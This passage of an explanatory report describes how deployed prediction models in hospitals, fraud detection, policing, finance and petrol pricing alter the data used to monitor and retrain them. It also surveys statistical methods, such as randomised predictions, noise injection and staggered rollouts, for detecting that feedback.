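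Retraining can make this kind of harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who is offered ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs. The hospital does not offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure gets a prediction of 9%, goes without ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, and it predicts 0% for similar patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital would have no record of any such patient receiving it.

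These studies show that the harm is possible, but not how common it is, because none measured how a model in use at a hospital changed that hospital's records. Balcarcel's patients are hypothetical, van Amsterdam and colleagues rely on proofs and numerical experiments, and Adam and colleagues themselves altered the labels.

### Fraud labels that depend on the alerts

A bank can avoid some censoring by letting suspicious payments through and investigating them afterwards, but investigators have time to check only a few. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on the one their industrial partner uses. Fixed rules block the most obvious frauds, and a model then ranks the payments that went through. Investigators call the holders of the riskiest cards and label those cards' recent payments as genuine or fraudulent.

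All other labels depend on customers, who may take weeks to notice and dispute a payment. After a set period, such as a month, the bank counts every undisputed payment as genuine. If neither the investigators nor the customer notices a fraud, it enters the training data as a genuine payment and stays there.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested ways of learning from the two kinds of label on 76.6 million online card payments. These covered 432 days between September 2013 and May 2015, and about 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. In the main test, investigators could check 100 cards a day, and all other labels arrived after a week. The larger of the two datasets, from 2014 and 2015, gave these averages:

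| Labels used for training | Checked cards that had fraud | AUC over all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' and delayed labels, in separate models | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32% | 0.87 |
| All labels from the past week, as if there were no delay | 30% | 0.96 |
| Investigators' and delayed labels, in one model | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 25% | 0.94 |

Two models, one trained on investigators' labels and the other on delayed labels, found fraud on 37 of every 100 cards checked when their scores were averaged, compared with 25 for a single model trained on both. In the single model, the delayed labels are so numerous that they outweigh the investigators' labels, which are more recent and concern the payments that are hardest to tell apart.

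In the table, the model that learned only from investigators' labels came second on the cards they checked but last over all payments. An operator who monitored it only through its alerts would not see how badly it ranked the other payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct for this selective checking by giving less weight to the payments most likely to be checked. This reduced the share of checked cards with fraud from 32% to 26%, because those payments are also the most likely to be fraudulent.

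Even the success rate of the alerts is hard to interpret, because the same number of checks finds more fraud when there is more to find. The rate peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, when there were fewest. The researchers therefore also divide the success rate by the best rate possible on that day. If investigators find 40 fraudulent cards in 100 checks and only 50 exist, the adjusted figure is 80%. But the bank doesn't know that there were 50 until the delayed labels arrive.

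A new model also changes how quickly labels arrive. Suppose 200 frauds get through every day, and within a week customers report half of those that investigators miss. If the old model leads investigators to 40 of the frauds, the bank knows of 120 after a week. If a better model leads them to 80, the bank knows of 140. The one-week count therefore rises 17% just after the launch, although the amount of fraud has not changed. The bank can avoid this false alarm by waiting until nearly all the labels are in, but then real changes also take longer to detect.

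### Police patrols and recorded crime

Police forces that use past crime records to decide where to patrol have the same problem as the bank, because patrols find crimes only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem with an urn model, in which each crime a patrol discovers makes another visit to that area more likely. According to Adam and colleagues' summary of the result, if two areas have even slightly different crime rates and the police count only the crimes they discover, all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate.

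Suppose a city has 100 patrols and each month divides them between two districts in proportion to the crimes that patrols found in each district the month before. A patrol finds a crime on 11% of visits to the first district and 10% of visits to the second. The patrols start out evenly divided. After a year, the first district gets 76% of them, and after two years 91%, although it accounts for only 52% of the crime.

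A monitor that compared the forecasts with recorded crime would detect no problem. When the city sends 76% of its patrols to the first district, about 78% of the crimes they discover are there, which is close to the forecast. Someone who used those records as a baseline would treat a return to evenly divided patrols as drift.

Counting crimes that residents report can limit the feedback, because residents can report a crime when no patrol is nearby. If residents report 55 crimes a month in the first district and 50 in the second, and the city counts these as well, the first district's share of patrols settles at about 53%. This works only if residents of both districts are equally willing to report crime, regardless of the number of patrols. If people in one district distrust the police and report half as many crimes, the city will assign patrols based on how much crime residents report rather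 than how much occurs.

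## How markets change when many firms use models

Unlike a police force's patrol records, which depend on its own decisions, a market price depends on the decisions of everyone who trades. A firm's baseline can therefore go out of date when its competitors adopt similar models. Economists encountered a version of this problem when governments began using statistical models to choose policies.

### The Lucas critique

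In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that people decide what to do partly by forecasting what the government will do. A change of policy therefore changes their behaviour, which in turn changes the relationships that a model has learned from past data.

One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. A seller who can charge more than before doesn't know at first whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are rising. In case it is the former, the seller produces a little more. Output therefore rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than sellers expected:

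$$y_t=a\,(\Delta p_t-\pi).$$

Here $y_t$ is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend, $\Delta p_t$ is inflation and $\pi$ is the inflation that sellers expect. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years. When inflation occasionally reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend, and an analyst who plots the records sees a stable relation between inflation and output. If the government then aims for 4% every year, sellers come to expect it and output returns to trend.

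Forecasters deal with such errors by shifting the model's intercept to match its recent mistakes. In the example, they would lower it by 1%, and the forecasts would be right again for as long as inflation stayed at 4%. But if the government asked what 6% inflation would do, the corrected model would again predict an extra 1% of output, and again be wrong. Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can predict the effect of a new policy. Similarly, a monitor with a rolling baseline may follow the data closely and still give no indication of how the next deployment will change them.

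The slope $a$ can change too. If general inflation becomes more erratic, sellers attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less to the rise. In Lucas's model, if the variance of general inflation starts equal to the variance of relative prices and then triples, the slope halves.

People's response also depends on how long they expect a policy to last. Lucas estimated that an investment tax credit that typically lasted one year and then disappeared for five would raise the capital firms want about 4.5 times as much as a credit they believed permanent. The figure is rough, and he thought slower adjustment would reduce it, but it shows that the size of a past credit is little help in predicting the effect of the next one.

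### Risk limits after a calm period

Many banks and funds limit their Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. VaR is in effect a monitor's threshold, which the firm calibrates on recent price changes. This monitor also triggers sales, because a firm whose VaR exceeds its limit has to sell assets.

Suppose 20 funds hold the same shares, and each limits its one-day VaR to £10 million. When the standard deviation of daily returns is 1%, VaR is 2.33% of the position, so each fund can hold £430 million of shares. After a calm year the measured standard deviation is 0.5%. The same limit now allows £860 million, and each fund doubles its position.

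Bad news then lowers prices by 2% and raises measured volatility back to 1%. Every fund is now over its limit and has to sell £430 million of shares, £8.6 billion in total. If each £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, prices fall by a further 8.6%. Each fund loses about £73 million, seven times the loss it was predicted by its monitor to exceed on one day in 100. The second fall raises measured volatility again, which forces more sales.

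In this example, the calm-period baseline makes a 2% fall look too rare. It puts the fall at four standard deviations, which a normal curve would produce about once in 125 years, but at the earlier volatility such a fall would come about every two months. The baseline also contains no day on which all the funds sold together, so it provides no information about the second, larger fall. If the funds had kept their original positions, the bad news would have cost each of them £8.6 million and forced nobody to sell.

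Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, work out this loop in a full model of a market. In the model, traders' beliefs about volatility are correct, so someone comparing forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong. While financial firms have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks and keep volatility below the level that news alone would cause. As losses use up their capital, volatility rises steeply and the prices of unrelated assets start to move together. The researchers consider it fairly harmless to ignore this feedback on perhaps 99.9% of trading days, but firms have risk limits for the other 0.1%.

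Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, gives the Russian crisis of 1998 as an example. The volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40, which would force a firm keeping its VaR constant to sell 60% of its position. A different rule had a similar effect in the stock market crash of 1987. Funds with about $100 billion, or 3% of the market, followed "portfolio insurance", which limits losses by selling as prices fall. According to Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, the market fell by around 10% in the last three trading days before the crash. The rule called for about $12 billion of sales in response, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion by Friday. A monitor of Friday's prices would have registered the 10% fall but not the $8 billion of sales still to come on Monday. Someone would have had to know the funds' positions and the rule they were following to see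 those sales coming.

There is good evidence that firms cut their positions when measured risk rises. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) examines eight large American banks and brokers. During the financial crisis, their VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five of its pre-crisis standard deviations. Their leverage, the ratio of assets to the firm's own capital, dropped by a similar amount in the second half of 2008, while the ratio of VaR to capital barely changed. Firms adjusted leverage only roughly in line with risk, however. Across the five investment banks in the group, leverage fell by 0.4% to 0.5% for each 1% rise in VaR per dollar of assets, whereas a strict limit on VaR relative to capital would imply a fall of 1%. The data don't show how much the sales added to volatility, and lenders may have forced some of the cuts.

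Firms calculate VaR from a window of past data, so it peaked in June 2009, six months after the volatility implied by option prices did. The window gave firms a baseline that was too calm before the crisis and too turbulent afterward.

Long historical records support this. *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) uses data from 60 countries, some going back to 1800. Volatility below its trend predicted banking crises, most strongly when it had lasted for five years, but the level of volatility did not. As a warning signal, below-trend volatility had an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An operator who relies on high volatility as a warning will usually get it after the crisis has begun. Cheap credit could produce both the calm and the later crisis, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that calm causes crises. However, the researchers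 also found that lending grew after calm periods, as the theory predicts.

### Trading signals after publication

A trading signal is a measurable feature of a company, such as a low share price relative to its assets, that has helped to predict which shares will do well. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) compared the returns on 97 published signals during the years the original researchers had studied, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication. Returns were 26% lower in the middle period than in the original study period, and 58% lower after publication. A signal that had earned 1% a month would earn 0.74% in the middle period and 0.42% after publication.

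Few traders could have used a signal before its publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the first fall as the most that luck and data mining (trying many signals and publishing the ones that happened to work) can explain. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

Swedroe gives more weight to luck in *When False Factors Are Exposed*, noting that about half of published signals earned nothing or lost money in later tests. The split between luck and trading depends on which signals one includes. In a May 2013 draft with 82 signals, McLean and Pontiff put the first fall at about 10% and the total at about 35%, which leaves 25 points for trading. But luck can't easily explain two of their other findings. Returns held up better in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where investors would find a signal costly to exploit. And after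 publication, a signal's returns became more correlated with those of other published signals, as one would expect if the same investors were using them all. Returns also fell furthest for the signals with the best original returns, but this is weaker evidence of trading because the luckiest signals would also have had the furthest to fall.

A fund that used the original study as its baseline would take years to notice the decline. If a signal's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3%, a drop in the average from 1% to 0.42% would take about nine years of data to reach two standard errors.

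The rise in correlation is more dangerous. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among ten signals, each with a monthly standard deviation of 3%. If the signals are uncorrelated, the portfolio's standard deviation is 0.95%. If the correlation between every pair rises to 0.3, the portfolio's standard deviation rises to 1.8%. Each signal's volatility stays the same, so a monitor that tracks each signal separately would not detect the change.

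### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds, which use statistical signals to choose shares, suddenly lost large amounts. Khandani and Lo cite press reports of losses between 5% and 30% so far that month. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

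The funds' holdings were secret, so Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated portfolios that bought the shares favoured by five common signals and sold short those they disfavoured. Using records of individual transactions, they also simulated a simple market maker, a trader who buys what others are selling and hopes to resell it soon at a higher price. The portfolios' returns suggest that funds began unwinding such positions in July, with a burst on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the opening of trading on 6 August until 1 p.m. The simulated market maker lost money that week but made money before and after. Khandani and Lo infer that funds were selling similar portfolios to reduce their borrowing, and that many real market makers stopped risking their capital from 8 August.

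Forced sales would explain why prices partly recovered on 10 August, because prices tend to bounce back when the selling stops. Bad news about the companies could also have moved their shares, but it would not normally explain the recovery. Khandani and Lo call their conclusions conjectures because they simulated portfolios and could not see who sold or why.

VoxEU takes the remark about 25 standard deviations as proof that Goldman had badly underestimated its standard deviations. That is compatible with forced selling, because a standard deviation estimated from years when the funds never all sold at once is a poor measure of risk in a week when they did.

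Borrowing magnified the funds' losses. LeCompte's *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?* summarises Khandani and Lo's estimate that returns on this kind of strategy fell steadily from 1995 to 2007 as more money followed it, and that the leverage funds needed had grown 4.5 times by 2007. A fund whose positions were worth twice its capital in 1995 would then have held positions worth nine times its capital, so a 2% loss on them would have wiped out 18% of its capital instead of 4%. A monitor that tracked only the return on the shares would have shown the same 2% loss in both cases. One that tracked a general share index might have shown very little, because these funds buy some shares and sell others, and much of the effect cancels out in the index.

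### Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations

Software that sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes they found occurred around the time the software became available.

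In a working paper from 2020, Assad and colleagues estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. They also looked at areas with exactly two stations:

| Stations that adopted the software | Change in the area's margins |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | +28% |

Stations whose margins were about to rise anyway might have been more likely to buy the software. To allow for this, the researchers used decisions by the brand's headquarters to predict which stations adopted it. That works only if headquarters didn't change anything else that affects margins at the same time, such as its general pricing strategy. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitors, though they should have if the software were simply setting better prices, for example by reacting faster to demand. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that the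 software "may have softened competition".

Suppose a competition authority had set up a monitor in 2016 to flag any station whose margin was well above its neighbour's. If both stations adopt the software and both margins rise from 8 cents a litre to just over 10, the gap between them stays at zero and the monitor flags neither. A national average might not reveal the change either. If areas like this account for a tenth of petrol sales and margins elsewhere stay the same, the average margin rises by less than 3%, which ordinary swings in the cost of fuel could hide.

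### Financial authorities on AI in 2025 and 2026

Financial authorities worry that AI models could make firms' trading more alike. Much of the international work goes through the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector*, examined how its members track the use of AI. According to elmerdata's blog post *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, the report concluded that this monitoring is still at an early stage. The FSB wants authorities to measure, among other things, how concentrated the use of popular models is and how easily firms could replace an outside AI service.

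AllMind AI's news summary *Global financial watchdogs to ramp up monitoring of AI* quotes the FSB's warning that reliance on similar models could lead to "herd-like behaviour", and describes the empirical evidence as limited. Researchers have measured the effects in simpler systems, such as VaR limits, published signals and petrol-pricing software. Those results make the warning plausible, but we can't tell from them how strongly today's AI models push firms towards the same trades.

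In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. These cover a firm's overall governance and the stages of developing and deploying a model, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). But good governance at each firm does not prevent all of them from making the same trade. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand show that limits that are prudent for each firm alone can worsen a crisis for all of them.

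The Financial Stability Board (2026) also reported that its members were concerned about several shocks striking at once and had discussed problems with data on financial firms other than banks. Those firms include hedge funds like those that lost money in August 2007. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20 group of large economies about the most advanced AI models. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) reports that his warning mainly concerned cyberattacks, although he also raised investors' borrowing.

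### Why one firm's experiments miss the effect

A firm may be unable to measure its own influence on the market, and so unable to adjust its baseline for it. Suppose one of the 20 funds sells £430 million of shares on a quiet day as a test. The price falls by 0.43%, less than the standard deviation of an ordinary day even in the calm period, so the fund can't distinguish the effect from chance. When all 20 funds sell, the price falls by 8.6%.

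A randomised trial also can't show whether widespread use of such models has made prices more volatile. The fund could send half its orders, chosen at random, through a new model and half through the old one, which would show which model trades more profitably in the market as it is. But both halves trade in the same market, so any added volatility affects them equally and doesn't appear in the difference between them.

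The fund also cannot repeat its test sale many times and multiply the average effect by 20, because the joint effect need not be proportional. A petrol station that tried the software while its only competitor did not would have found no change in margins, even though margins rose 28% when both used it. In share markets, the traders who normally buy may withdraw when everyone else is selling, as they seem to have done in August 2007. London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed violently on its opening day in 2000, is a physical example. As the bridge moved, people shifted their weight to keep their balance, which pushed it further. Danielsson and Shin report that in later tests the movement grew only slightly until there were 156 people on the bridge, then increased sharply with ten more, so a test with 100 people would have suggested that the bridge was safe.

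The same mistake can make retraining look safe. If 100 firms publish forecasts and the outcome moves by 1.2 for every unit change in their average, a firm that changes only its own forecast by one unit moves the outcome by 0.012. That effect is far below the level at which retraining diverges, but if all 100 firms retrain on the same data, their forecasts diverge.

Measuring the joint effect requires comparing whole markets, or periods, with different numbers of adopters. Assad and colleagues could compare markets because petrol stations compete locally, which gave them many small markets within one country. A national share market has no such divisions, and a fund cannot control how many of its competitors adopt a model or when.

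## Telling drift caused by the model from other drift

Suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers default, and the share rises to 15% after the lender launches a model that sets interest rates. The model may have caused the rise by charging more to borrowers it rates as risky, some of whom can no longer afford the repayments. A recession could also have caused it, or a software update that corrupted the income field and led the lender to approve people it would once have refused. An ordinary drift detector only compares old data with new, so it would raise the same alarm for all three causes if they changed the data in the same way.

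The right response depends on the cause. The lender should repair the model if the income field is corrupted, and change its pricing policy if high interest is causing the defaults. In a recession, it may have to accept 15% as normal and retrain the model to match.

Retraining would be a mistake if interest is the cause. Suppose the true default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate, because interest rises with the prediction. A model that predicts 10% then produces a default rate of 15%. Repeated retraining, as with the demand forecast, moves the rate towards a stable point of 20%, where the predictions match the outcomes. The lender may then accept as normal a default rate twice what it was before the launch. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that model updates in such settings are likely to cause further drift, which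 the operator must then respond to.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not reveal the cause of drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the process that generates the data has changed. In one of its examples, sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the recorded link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before. If nobody records severity, the records alone cannot show that the treatment's effect has stayed the same.

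The date of a change in the data is weak evidence of whether the model caused it, because operators often launch a model alongside other changes and people may take months to respond to the model. An operator can learn more by deliberately varying the predictions and checking whether the data change in response.

### Swapping predictions by region

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed CheckerBoard detection to find performative drift even while other drift occurs. It temporarily replaces the model with a crude rule that divides the range of one feature into regions. The rule gives every case in a region the same prediction and gives neighbouring regions opposite predictions. After a set number of cases, called a trial period, it swaps the predictions.

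To test whether its decisions change who applies, a lender might approve every applicant with a below-average income and refuse everyone else for 1,000 applications, then do the opposite for the next 1,000. If approved applicants encourage people like themselves to apply, low-income applications will become more common in the first period and high-income ones in the second. A recession might also bring in more low-income applicants, but that increase would not reverse every time the lender switched rules.

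To measure the response, the method compares a window of cases at the start of each trial period with one at the end. It calculates how the density of cases changed where the predictions were correct and where they were wrong, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tried this on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, repeating each setting 50 times. In most of the simulations, a correct prediction made similar cases slightly more common. Longer trial periods made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up. But detection became much less likely when sudden intrinsic drift occurred more often than the swaps. A cluster of cases that moved from one region into the next during a trial period could also cause a false detection or hide a real effect.

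In streams without feedback, the method still reported performative drift in 0% to 20% of runs. The researchers consider this low, but they had set the test's threshold at 1%, so the observed false-alarm rate was up to 20 times the nominal rate. An operator who gets a single positive result would be wise to repeat the experiment before acting on it.

They also tried two standard drift detectors: ADWIN, which monitors the incoming data for changes, and DDM, which checks for a rise in the model's errors. When they paired ADWIN with a simple model that caused feedback, it detected the drift reliably at all but the weakest setting and did better than CheckerBoard. DDM never detected the drift, because the feedback did not make the model less accurate. But ADWIN would have raised the same alarm for intrinsic drift. Since ADWIN doesn't change the model's predictions, an operator could use a detector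 like it to notice drift and run an experiment only when the cause matters.

The timing of the experiment also matters. In one set of runs, CheckerBoard detected the feedback every time when it controlled all the predictions, 58% of the time when the ordinary model handled a quarter of cases, and 4% when the model handled half. The main reason for the decline was that the ordinary model had pushed the data into a stable state and kept them there, leaving no further drift to detect. Having fewer experimental cases had less effect. When the other predictions came from random guessing, which causes no feedback of its own, CheckerBoard could lose up to 75% of cases before its detection rate fell much.

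A negative result for an established model therefore does not show that the old baseline is still valid. In the demand example, the forecast had settled at 0.6, but the original threshold still produced twice as many false alarms as intended.

Since no dataset with known performative drift existed, the researchers added artificial feedback to three real ones. Detection was nearly perfect on the drinking water and loan data, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed at every feedback strength on the card payment data, where only 0.172% of payments were fraudulent. At that rate, about 84% of windows of 100 payments contain no fraud, and a window would need about 5,800 payments to contain ten frauds on average.

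### Random predictions and their outcomes

CheckerBoard is for detecting changes in which cases arrive. The test that Gower-Winter and Krempl published in July 2026 is for detecting outcome performativity, in which a prediction changes what later happens to the same case. The operator assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, waits for the outcomes and compares them between the two groups with a chi-squared test.

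Patients whom a model flags return to hospital more often than other patients even if nobody acts on the flag, because the model picks out people who are already ill. Random assignment is therefore essential, since it makes the two groups being compared alike on average in everything except the prediction.

Let $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ be the shares of cases with outcome 1 after a prediction of 0 and of 1, and let $\bar\alpha$ be the average of the two shares. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

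$$N=\chi^2_\delta\,\frac{2\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2},$$

where $\chi^2_\delta$ is the value that the test statistic must exceed, 3.841 at the usual 5% level. If the rates are 10% and 12%, the fraction is 489.5 and $N$ is about 1,880.

This sample size is too small for reliable detection, although they present it as the minimum. They calculate the test statistic for a table in which each group has exactly its expected number of outcomes, then choose $N$ so that the statistic equals 3.841. But real counts vary by chance around the expected ones. With 1,880 cases per group, the square root of the statistic is roughly normal with a mean of 1.96 and a standard deviation of 1. The test detects the effect only when this square root exceeds 1.96, which happens about half the time.

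For an 80% chance of detection, the statistic's mean has to be 0.84 higher, at 2.80. The mean grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so the operator needs $(2.80/1.96)^2$, or about 2.04, times as many cases, which is about 3,840 per group. With only 1,000 patients per group, a hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% only if the rise were at least about 4 percentage points. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with a given budget "regions of indistinguishability".

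The result can help explain an alarm. Suppose a prediction of 1 raises the outcome rate from 10% to 12%, and a new model makes that prediction for 30% of cases instead of 10%. The switch should then raise the overall rate by about 0.4 percentage points. If the monitor shows a rise of 3 points, most of it must have another cause.

A negative result is harder to use, because opposite effects can cancel. If a prediction of 1 lowers one group's risk from 30% to 20% and raises another's from 10% to 20%, and the groups are equally large, the overall rate is 20% under either prediction. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test cannot rule out an effect in such cases. The test also assumes correct labels, which the operator has to wait for.

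The researchers compared their test with an earlier one by Adam and colleagues, which checks whether the share of positive cases that the model identifies has changed since launch. On data with simulated feedback, the older test was less consistent, even though it used whole datasets and the new test used a tenth of each. It did worst when the model was accurate, because only wrong predictions changed the outcomes and there were few of them. The older test's code was unavailable, so the researchers rebuilt it from a written description that left out some details.

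To test on real behaviour, they used the Open Bandit Dataset from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had shown some recommendations in random positions. They treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome, though a position on a page is only a stand-in for a prediction about a person. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that they detected it in only 52% of random samples of size 100,000.

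### The cost of deliberately wrong predictions

Both tests require the operator to make predictions it knows to be poor. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a coin flip is right half the time. Using coin flips for 7,680 cases, enough for 80% power in the example above, would produce about 3,070 more mistakes than using the model. On a shopping site, each mistake might lose a click. A hospital would have to tell clinicians that some very ill patients were low-risk. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that operators need another method where making such predictions is unethical or impractical.

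A hospital could run the outcome test before deployment, or randomise only patients near the cutoff, whose correct classification is already in doubt. The second option makes mistakes less harmful but measures the effect only for those patients. A bank can exempt a small random share of payments from its model's decisions, as the next section describes.

For models that output a number, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose adding a little random noise to each prediction. Nothing else in the system depends on the noise. If tomorrow's predictions are higher for cases that happened to get positive noise today, the model must be influencing its own inputs. With linear feedback, the analyst regresses tomorrow's predictions on today's noise, and the slope $\beta$ shows how much of a change in one prediction carries over to the next. Its standard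 error is roughly

$$\frac{s}{\sigma_\nu\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the natural variation in the predictions, $\sigma_\nu$ that of the added noise and $n$ the number of cases. With $s=0.5$, $\sigma_\nu=0.1$ and 100,000 cases, it is 0.016, so a slope of 0.05 would stand out clearly. Halving the noise would require four times as many cases for the same precision. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the same trade-off, in which more noise measures the feedback better but makes the published predictions worse.

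Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 historical records from a search engine's classifier, using half of them to simulate feedback. The simulated feedback followed half a dozen rules that did not fit their equations, but the method still recovered its general shape. However, the method cannot detect a shift that is the same for every case, because such a shift moves the noisier predictions and the others equally. A monitor's baseline could therefore move a long way without the method detecting it. When people see only a yes-or-no decision, small noise is informative only for cases so close to the cutoff that the noise changes the decision.

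### When past records are enough

Sometimes the records already contain the variation that an experiment would create. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues examine when an analyst can use data from an earlier model to work out how predictions affect outcomes, provided that each prediction was recorded.

Suppose a model uses one feature, a borrower's debt, and its predicted risk of default equals that debt on some scale. The actual risk rises by 0.5 for every unit of debt. The debt might cause the whole rise, or it might cause 0.2 while the lender's response to the prediction causes the other 0.3. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and more records of the same kind would not show which is right.

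If past predictions were partly random, for example because the lender added noise to protect privacy, borrowers with the same debt received different predictions. The analyst can compare their outcomes to estimate the effect of the prediction itself. The comparison is valid only for predictions within the range that the noise covered. If past predictions for a certain kind of borrower ranged from 10% to 15%, the records contain no evidence about how those borrowers would fare if a new model predicted 40%.

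A cutoff can serve the same purpose. If a hospital books appointments only for patients with a predicted risk above 30%, patients at 29% and 31% are almost alike apart from the appointment. If 29% of those just below the cutoff return and 16% of those just above it do, the appointments nearly halve the risk. This assumes nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. To apply the estimate to patients far from the cutoff, the analyst must also assume that an appointment has the same effect whatever the patient's features.

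The third method works when the model is more complicated than the relation it predicts. If debt itself raises the risk of default in a straight line but the model's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. This is the least reliable of the three methods, because an analyst who wrongly assumed the straight line would attribute to the model a curve that debt itself produced.

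In experiments that added artificial effects of predictions to census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that a little noise in the predictions made it possible to estimate those effects. Without noise or either of the other two conditions, 200,000 records were too few, and including past predictions as an input made forecasts of outcomes under a new model less accurate than leaving them out. Even when one of the conditions holds, the researchers recommend using such estimates for gradual updates, because errors grow as the new model's predictions move away from the old ones.

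### Effects on one case and on a whole population

All these comparisons can miss a response by the whole population. If a bank uses a new fraud model for a random half of its payments, fraudsters cannot tell which half a payment will fall into, so they change tactics in both. Both halves then drift alike, and the bank may wrongly conclude that its model did not cause the drift. Similarly, a fund that splits its orders at random between two models cannot measure their effect on the market's volatility by comparing the two sets of orders.

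Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that if people affect one another, changing one person's prediction is different from deploying a new model on everyone. Their method, like most randomised experiments, assumes that people don't affect one another. Statisticians call such effects between people interference.

Interference can make an effect look too large. Suppose 100 sellers on a website make ten sales each, and the site gives a random half of them a more prominent place. Those sellers now make 15 sales each and the others make five, so the measured gain is ten sales per seller. If every seller got the same prominence, they would all make ten sales again, and the gain would be zero.

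Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this kind of error on Airbnb. The company raised guest fees on some long-standing hosts' listings and lowered them on others, so guests could avoid the higher fees by booking a similar listing. The researchers sorted listings into clusters that the same guests tended to view. In a quarter of the clusters they randomised each listing separately, and in the rest they gave the whole cluster the same fee. They estimate that interference accounted for 32.6% of the apparent effect when they randomised listings separately. The true share may be higher because guests can also compare listings from different clusters.

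Cluster randomisation gives less precise results from the same number of listings. In a second Airbnb experiment, on price suggestions, the estimated share was 54%, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Small experiments can also underestimate an effect. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, by two researchers at the gaming company Roblox, describes a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in trials before either of its two launches. The platform's main measures improved after each launch, possibly because creators redesigned their thumbnails once the format was widely available. The paper doesn't explain how the analysts separated the format's effect from other changes after the launches, so unrelated drift may have contributed.

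Shared training data can cause interference even if users never interact. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a new algorithm that leads its users to engage with more recent posts. If the old algorithm also learns from those users' clicks, it starts recommending such posts too, and the difference between the two groups shrinks. The operator can prevent this by training each algorithm only on its own group's data, but this is often impractical.

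### Staggered launches

A firm that launches a model in stages can compare them to look for interference. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from LinkedIn in which the estimated effect of a change shrank as more of the market received it. Competition would produce that pattern, since an advantage is worth less once rivals have it too. On a social network the estimate might grow, because people comment more when their friends do.

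The shrinkage could also come from something else that changed between stages. Han and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses only people whose own treatment stayed the same. It checks whether their outcomes changed more if many of their friends or competitors had started receiving the treatment between stages. Everyone in the comparison is exposed to the same seasonal changes, so those alone should not produce this difference.

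The operator can measure a population's response by launching the model in whole regions, in random order. Suppose a bank launches its model in six of 12 regions, and the share of payments above the monitor's threshold rises from 1.0% to 1.8% there. In the six regions that don't have the model yet, it rises from 1.0% to 1.3%. The best estimate is that the model caused 0.5 percentage points of the rise and the other 0.3 would have happened anyway. *Model-assisted inference for dynamic causal effects in staggered rollout cluster randomized experiments* (2025) recommends such designs where an organisation can't randomise all its groups at once.

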